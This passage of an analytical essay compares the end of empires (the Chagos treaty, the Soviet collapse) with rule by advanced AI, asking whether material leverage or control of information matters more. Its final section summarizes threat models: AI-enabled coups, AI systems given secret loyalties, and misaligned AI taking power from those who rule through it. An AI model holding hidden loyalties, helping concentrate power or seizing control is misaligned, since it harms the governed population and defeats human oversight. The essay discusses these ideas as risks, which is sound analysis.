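Mauritius had almost no power to enforce its legal claim to the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, where Britain and the United States wanted to keep a military base. Britain separated the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It then evicted as many as 2,000 people so that the United States could build the base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonization of Mauritius and should end its administration of the islands as soon as possible.

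Mauritius could not expel the British from the Chagos Islands or do them serious harm, yet Britain opened negotiations in 2022 and signed a treaty in May 2025. According to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026), Mauritius would gain sovereignty and Britain would pay it at least £120 million a year to lease Diego Garcia for at least 99 years. A wish to save money cannot explain why Britain agreed to pay for the use of an island it already controlled.

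Britain's wish to protect the military base on Diego Garcia can explain why it agreed to cede the Chagos Islands to Mauritius. The Mauritian prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, has pointed out that the British government told Parliament the treaty would give the base a legal certainty it had never had. On this reasoning, court rulings mattered to Britain because they might one day make the base harder to supply or use. The threat to the base came from ideas, since it depended on other governments and courts accepting the Mauritian claim, but Britain's concern was with a military asset. The threat led to a limited concession, under which Mauritius would hold title to the islands while American bombers went on using the runway.

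Even that concession has stalled. The United States initially welcomed the treaty, but in January 2026, during a quarrel with European governments over Greenland, President Trump called the treaty "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". In the House of Lords, Conservatives argued that ratification would breach a 1966 agreement between Britain and the United States about the base. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) argued that they had misread the agreement, but the government delayed the debate, and the bill had not passed when the parliamentary session ended. In September Trump called the treaty "a terrible deal" when he met the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham. The next day the Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, said that Britain could not go ahead without American support.

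The war with Iran had meanwhile made the base more valuable. Timothy Walker writes in *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (Institute for Security Studies, 2026) that Iranian attacks on American bases in the Gulf increased the importance of a more distant one. Iran also fired missiles at Diego Garcia in March, without success. Walker argues that Mauritius surrendered its leverage by promising that the base could stay. But Mauritius may have had little leverage, because it could never have removed the base, and Britain would probably not have signed without the promise. Mauritius's best remaining opportunity may come in 2036, when the current British-American agreements over Diego Garcia expire.

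As of late November 2026, Britain still administered the islands and the treaty was unratified. *US official confirms Chagos talks amid reports Trump may buy strategic islands* (Razdan, 2026) reported in June that Washington was in "active talks" to secure the base and was considering an offer to Mauritius. allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026) reported that Burnham and Ramgoolam promised a joint plan after a Commonwealth summit in early November, with a first deadline in December. Burnham then spoke of a "recast" of the agreement. Ramgoolam told his parliament in mid-November that without a clear roadmap by the end of the year, Mauritius might pursue other options under international law. Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation* reported on 23 November that neither London nor Washington had officially replied.

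The Chagossians, whom Britain removed from the islands, have had little say in the transfer of sovereignty to Mauritius. The United Nations treats the islands as part of Mauritius, so the right of self-determination belongs to Mauritius as a whole rather than to the islanders as a separate people. Some Chagossians oppose the transfer. In November the Court of Appeal in London rejected a challenge by a group of Chagossians who wanted Britain to reconsider their right to return before any change of sovereignty.

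### The Soviet collapse

Several possible causes of the end of empire were absent in the Soviet case. No world war had just exhausted the Soviet Union, its citizens could not vote their rulers out, and the salt-water test exempted it from the United Nations' rules on colonies. It still lost its outer empire in 1989, when it let allied communist governments fall across Eastern Europe, and its inner empire in 1991, when it broke up into fifteen states. An explanation that fits the first loss may not fit the second as well.

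In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000/01), the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explained the Soviet retreat from the Cold War mainly by economic decline. Soviet growth had slowed since the 1970s, while the military took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of GDP, against about 6 per cent in the United States. The Soviet Union also had to subsidise its allies and was cut off from the international production networks through which Western firms shared the cost of new technology. On this view, almost any Soviet leadership would have come under growing pressure to reduce its commitments. They noted that many conservatives and senior officers accepted the need for cuts and had no convincing alternative.

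Some of the evidence predates Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985. In December 1981 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, decided against sending troops to crush the Solidarity movement in Poland. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, warned his colleagues that Western sanctions would be a heavy burden. But the Polish army imposed martial law three days later, so it remains unknown whether the Soviet leadership would have let Poland go.

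In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), a reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, Robert English argued that decline created a problem for Soviet leaders but did not determine how they would solve it. In 1985 the economy was growing slowly rather than collapsing, and most of the Politburo expected Gorbachev to restore discipline and efficiency, not to give up Eastern Europe. The worst of the crisis came after 1988, partly as a result of his reforms. In English's account, Gorbachev chose retreat because of "new thinking", a set of beliefs about common security and the Soviet Union's place in Europe. Scholars and officials had developed these ideas since the cultural thaw of the 1950s and 1960s, when the Soviet economy was still growing fast.

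Brooks and Wohlforth argued that decline explained the general move towards retrenchment, but conceded that it did not determine every decision and that ideas and personalities could affect the form and speed of the retrenchment. English conceded that the decline was real and that it gave the reformers their opportunity. They therefore disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what would have happened under a different leader.

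In the first of Fearon's two imagined cases, the Soviet Union declines without Gorbachev as its leader. This is easy to imagine, because three elderly leaders had died in less than two and a half years and the Politburo could have chosen another cautious one. Such a leader would probably have cut some spending and kept Eastern Europe for a good while longer. North Korea and Cuba suffered much deeper economic shocks in the 1990s, after losing Soviet support, and neither government gave up power. Neither had an empire to abandon, so these cases show only that hardship alone does not force a communist government to give up power.

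In the second case, Gorbachev and his ideas stay but the economy thrives. This combination is much harder to make coherent, because a Politburo presiding over rapid growth would have had less reason to pick a reformer, and a reformer would have had less reason to take risks. Brooks and Wohlforth emphasized this point because it means that the influence of the new ideas was partly a product of decline. Their point is partly answered by the fact that, according to English's dates, the ideas existed before the decline. But the ideas had been in research institutes for twenty years without changing Soviet policy very much. The most likely reading, given in the last row of the table, is that both causes were necessary for a retreat as early and complete as that of 1989.

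Neither account explains why the Soviet Union itself broke up, which Gorbachev tried to prevent. The best evidence on this comes from Mark Beissinger's *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002), which uses a record of more than 6,000 demonstrations between 1987 and 1992. Beissinger describes a tide in which each protest changed what people elsewhere thought was possible. An early campaign in Estonia opposed phosphate mining. Demands then moved to language, autonomy and finally independence. Georgians, Moldovans and Ukrainians saw people in the Baltic republics go unpunished for things that would have meant prison a few years before. By 1991 many people thought the break-up was inevitable, though almost nobody had imagined it in 1987.

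Beissinger argues that Gorbachev's political opening made the first protests possible, and he does not claim that nationalism started the process. Groups with their own republic, a large population and many city dwellers found it easier to organize. He treats nationalism as both a cause and an effect of the state's weakness. This is persuasive, but his evidence cannot show how much nationalism contributed on its own, because protest and state weakness each increased the other and so did not vary independently.

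The Soviet Union still had millions of soldiers, so a shortage of troops does not explain its collapse, though it partly explains the end of British rule in India. Soviet troops killed about twenty demonstrators in Tbilisi in 1989, well over a hundred people in Baku in 1990 and fourteen in Vilnius in January 1991. Gorbachev would not order repression on a larger scale or keep it up for long, so the killings caused outrage without restoring control. When hard-liners tried to seize power in August 1991, some of the units they relied on would not attack the Russian parliament.

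The Central Asian republics were in much the same position as Gabon. In a referendum in March 1991, more than 90 percent of their voters supported keeping a reformed union. That December, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed, without consulting the Central Asian republics. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, wanted Gorbachev's power, and some of his advisers thought that Russia was subsidizing the poorer republics and would reform faster without them.

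International norms had not required any of this, but they affected which territories became states. Foreign governments quickly recognized the fifteen republics that the Soviet constitution ranked highest. Chechnya, which ranked lower because it lay inside Russia, also declared independence in 1991. Almost no government recognized it, and Russia invaded three years later.

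## Would information or material leverage matter more under rule by advanced AI?

The coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because some units would not attack the Russian parliament. Some researchers fear that future rulers will not have to worry about such refusals, because advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and most other workers. Advanced AI here means systems that can do nearly all of that work as well as people can. A small group might rule through such systems, or the systems might come to govern with no person in control.

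The end of the European empires suggests an argument about what people would most need to keep in either case:

1. Colonized peoples regained self-rule mainly through material causes.
2. A population ruled by or through advanced AI would depend on similar causes to regain self-rule.
3. So losing material leverage would harm its chances more than controlled information would.

Leverage is the ability to harm a ruler or to withhold something the ruler needs. A ruler controls information by deciding what people can read, hear and say to one another. The argument in this section is inferred from colonial history, not taken from a published author. Published work on AI mainly addresses whether rulers would still need the people they ruled.

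### What the colonial evidence can support

The first premise is too strong. In French West Africa the principle of equal citizenship helped make the empire more expensive, and Macleod said that the deaths at Hola had changed his mind about how Britain could govern. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that rulers seldom gave up a territory they valued unless someone had made it difficult or expensive to keep.

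Even the weaker version is incomplete, because colonized people in places like India and the Gold Coast did not control many of the material causes, such as Japan's conquests, Britain's debts and American pressure on the pound during the Suez crisis. A population under AI rule might likewise be freed by a war between its rulers, in which case its own lack of leverage would matter less than the argument implies.

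Colonial history is also poor evidence about controlled information. Colonial governments censored newspapers and sent spies to meetings, but none could follow every conversation. To show that lost leverage does more harm than controlled information, we would need cases of both. Many colonies, such as Upper Volta, had little leverage, but no colonial ruler chose nearly everything that people heard. Wimmer and Feinstein's result on literacy does not help, because they did not measure who controlled what people read.

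### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. If machines become more competitive in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship, that need disappears, and people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize power. For example, a state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to protect workers, who would then have less say in how companies used AI.

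Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more concerned with deliberate seizures of power. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), they point out that coups have needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. They describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone who built the systems could give them secret loyalties that would be hard to detect. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

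The AI company Anthropic gives the same reason for worrying about concentrated power. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's document on how its model Claude should behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks.

Attlee admitted to Bevin that Britain had always governed India through Indians, which supports this view of institutions, and Porter's account of the empire extends it beyond India. The second premise is therefore well supported as a description of how rulers have depended on people in the past, but these authors think a population might no longer be able to use that dependence under AI rule.

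Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about who would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he accepts that states would have less incentive to serve citizens whose work had no economic value. But he expects a few people to gain power, rather than everyone to lose it. Even if nobody earned wages, the owners of capital would still receive income, and senior politicians and executives would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. He thinks this reasoning fails if the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people did not intend. If the systems are aligned, he guesses that extreme concentration of power is about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans.

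For someone who owns no capital, the difference may not matter much, because the ruler no longer needs that person in either case. Even owners would have leverage only while the state enforced their property rights.

### Which pressures would remain

The table lists six pressures that led colonial powers to leave. The last column is an inference from the colonial cases and the work on AI, and none of these authors gives the answers in this form.

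| Pressure | Colonial example | Would a ruler with capable AI still face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Railwaymen in French West Africa held up exports for five months | Only in work that machines cannot do as cheaply |
| Local soldiers and officials | Attlee doubted that Britain could rely on the Indian Army | Hardly, if AI systems replace them and obey |
| Cost of repression | France kept about 400,000 troops in Algeria | Much less, because surveillance and force would need fewer people |
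| Voters in the metropole | French voters approved self-determination for Algeria | Only if elections still decide who controls the AI |
| Outside powers | Washington threatened Dutch aid over Indonesia | Yes, as long as a rival has comparable strength |
| World opinion | The FLN publicized French torture at the United Nations | Yes, if the ruler needs allies or cares what people think |

Strikes raised the cost of empire because rulers needed the strikers' labor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that taxes AI instead of workers with a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from oil or another resource. Such a state has little incentive to look after its people, so the paper proposes introducing a tax on AI use before governments lose that incentive. Its examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it claims most citizens live in abject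 poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, monarchies that share much of their oil income but do not let citizens choose or remove the ruler. People without economic leverage could therefore be comfortable and still not govern themselves.

The comparison with oil states has other problems. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that makes the same comparison, objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show why Norway escaped the resource curse. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Institutions may be able to outlast a government's need for its people's work if they are strong enough beforehand, but one country is little evidence for this.

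Labour would probably not lose its value all at once. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. The people in those teams could still strike, although there might be far fewer of them.

The ability of soldiers and officials to refuse bad orders is the hardest form of leverage to replace with a promise that AI will refuse them. The legal essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that Claude's constitution does not govern the version that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. When the department demanded access for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, it was the company that refused, over uses such as fully autonomous weapons. The power to refuse had moved from thousands of soldiers to the managers of one firm, whom a government may find easier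 to pressure or replace.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. People could then still disobey orders, though a government that feared its own army would have a reason to cheat. Such a government could also avoid the slow change of mind that spread among Portuguese officers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

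AI already makes repression cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. Such savings could have mattered in India, where Britain would have needed more than 570,000 soldiers to match the ratio of troops to people that the Dutch had in Indonesia. If surveillance and drones had let each soldier do the work of ten, Britain would have needed only about 57,000, or roughly 4 per cent of its armed forces at the end of 1946. Attlee would then have had enough troops, but he would still have believed that the British public would object to the shootings.

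*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. A regime can threaten a human dissident with prison, but not an AI agent, which also has no positive feelings about the regime. Automation would also leave more and more citizens redundant and disaffected. This is a reasonable warning to dictators, but disaffected people have less to bargain with if they have no work to withhold. And an AI agent that undermined a dictator would not necessarily hand power to the public.

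Published authors disagree most directly about whether voters would keep real power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to hold AI agents legally liable, responds to fears of disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that people will keep their votes but real power will move to automated processes, because institutions will come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and voters choose whoever offers the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

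French Algeria's rigged elections gave Muslims little power. Votes give people leverage only if losing an election hurts the ruler. In a democracy it does, so *How to Count AIs* is right that votes give leverage to begin with, but it does not show that they would still do so once a government could do without the voters.

Outside powers could still restrain a ruler with AI if they had capable AI of their own or something the ruler needed. In a podcast that Reed hosted in June 2026, his guest estimated that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years for their own AI effort, and thought they probably would not undertake it. Their alternative was to control something that stays scarce when intelligence is abundant. Even then, the United States would have more leverage than these allies and a reason to stop depending on them. If one country pulled far enough ahead,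 nobody could force it to back down as Washington forced Britain to over Suez. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a global government, which could last an extremely long time because it would have no competitors.

The influence of world opinion depends heavily on outside powers. Dulles cared about Asian and African views because he was competing with Moscow, and a ruler without competitors would have no such reason. World opinion could still matter to rulers who wanted to think well of themselves.

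### Leverage that people cannot organize

If most of these pressures weakened, people would have good reason to protect their material leverage. But the inference is about how losing that leverage compares with having information controlled, and the main objection is that leverage is of little use to people who cannot act together. To strike, people must agree on an aim, know that others will join and arrange to feed their families. Someone who stops them from talking can make them powerless even though the ruler still needs their work.

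People's usable leverage over a ruler is roughly *p* × *v*, where *p* is the chance that they manage to withhold their cooperation together and *v* is what the ruler would lose if they did. Suppose a general strike would cost the ruler £100 million and has a one in five chance of happening, so its expected cost is £20 million. If machines do half the work, *v* falls to £50 million and the expected cost to £10 million. If the ruler instead uses censorship and surveillance to cut the chance of a strike to one in fifty, the expected cost falls to £2 million, even though everyone's work is as valuable as before. Automation would reduce leverage more than this only if it went further. If machines did 99 per cent of the work and the chance of a strike stayed at one in five, the expected cost would be £200,000.

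So the conclusion holds only if AI reduces the value of people's cooperation by a larger factor than it reduces their ability to organize. The fact that leverage mattered in decolonization is not enough to support it.

The colonial and Soviet cases give some support to the objection. Soviet factories and the Soviet army depended on people throughout the 1970s, yet there was no wave of protest until Gorbachev loosened political controls. People held back partly because they feared prison and partly because they didn't know what others thought, so the case doesn't show the effect of information alone. In India, the arrest of Congress organizers in August 1942 turned a disciplined movement into scattered violence that troops could defeat. In French West Africa in 1947, better surveillance than police spies could provide might have shown officials which merchants and relatives were feeding the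 strikers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, makes a related criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that they treat people as passive onlookers, leave out collective action, and assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain any revolution. He draws on social movement research to argue that ideas, organization and political opportunity jointly produce mobilization. A shared account of who is to blame can turn separate grievances into a movement. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are often skilled professionals, and he thinks they may be better placed to organize than earlier displaced workers.

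Jedlička argues persuasively that people would resist, but less persuasively that resistance would work. His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and he accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. If resistance requires ideas, organization and opportunity, a ruler needs to block only one of them, and the easiest way might be to block communication.

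Some governments, or people working for them, already seem to be using AI for this. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool, analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights, and draft promotional material that described passing the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. The monitoring was aimed at people's opinions and also at where and when they would gather.

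Elections can suffer in the same way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats voting as a way for people to control a government, but notes that the government can limit this control by restricting what people say. AI makes the problem worse if rulers have more of it than everyone else. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and argues that when AI systems select what citizens see and believe before public institutions notice, the state's authority comes to depend on AI's power over information. This theoretical claim probably underrates the power of a state that can still send police to a data centre. But whoever gives the police their orders may also rely on an AI system to know what is happening.

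### Ideas without leverage

The opposite objection is that well-informed people without leverage may fail to influence anyone. The Chagossians' eviction is well known, and they can speak to newspapers, lobby Parliament and bring cases in British courts. But they have had little say in what happens to their islands, because neither Britain nor the United States needs anything from them. The 1960 United Nations declaration had no visible effect on Portuguese policy until the wars in Africa turned Portuguese officers against their government.

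Lost leverage may also be harder to recover than lost communication. When Gorbachev relaxed controls on speech, Soviet citizens still had jobs, republics and relatives in the army, and within four years they had used them to break up the state. If machines had been doing the work and the policing, the same freedom might have produced only large demonstrations. This is a reason to think the inference is right about the long run.

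*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives a useful standard for deciding when a loss is permanent, which is whether people can still, in practice, use institutions to challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. More automation is not enough to show that a loss is permanent. By this standard, a population could live without wages and still rule itself if it kept control of courts, elections and the off switch. But it is unclear what would make a ruler respect those institutions once the people had nothing to withhold.

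Before AI replaces most workers and soldiers, however, information may matter more. People would still have the leverage to demand a share in owning AI, limits on military automation or human control of the police, but only if they understood what they were about to lose. Davidson thinks society can respond to gradual disempowerment as it emerges, partly because people could use AI to understand it. A ruler who controlled the AI's answers would remove much of that chance. *Who's in Charge* also raises the possibility that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while expressing values that people working alone would not. The workers with the most leverage left could then be those who rely most on AI to form their opinions.

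Neither objection is based on an observed case of rule by advanced AI. The idea that information matters most before the change and leverage matters most after it is an inference from the colonial and Soviet cases, not a finding of the AI literature.

### Where the comparison with empire fails

Powell and Macleod could be ashamed of Hola because they thought British officials should not treat prisoners that way. An AI system in charge of a government might care more about the people it ruled than any colonial governor did, or not care about them at all. If it cared, it might treat them well even if they had no leverage, but appeals to a shared norm would not help if it didn't. The values its developers had managed to give it could therefore matter more than either information or leverage.

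A person who ruled through AI would be more like a colonial ruler, though perhaps only briefly. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI systems, with few people available to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could then easily take power themselves.

Colonial powers also had rivals and often answered to voters at home. The Netherlands feared losing American aid, and the parents of French conscripts could vote. A single dominant ruler would have no rivals or voters to answer to, though several competing rulers might. Hadshar warns in *Extreme power concentration* that surveillance, persuasion and control technologies could let small groups entrench their rule, which would also remove domestic rivals.

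The largest difference may be that colonial rulers could go home. Britain itself remained intact after giving up India, and Belgian companies expected to go on mining in the Congo. Someone who ruled a population at home through AI would have nowhere to retreat to and could lose everything by giving way. The nearest colonial parallel is Southern Rhodesia, where the white minority held on until 1980, long after Britain had left the rest of its African colonies. A shortage of white soldiers helped bring that government to negotiate, but a ruler with an army of machines would not face such a shortage.
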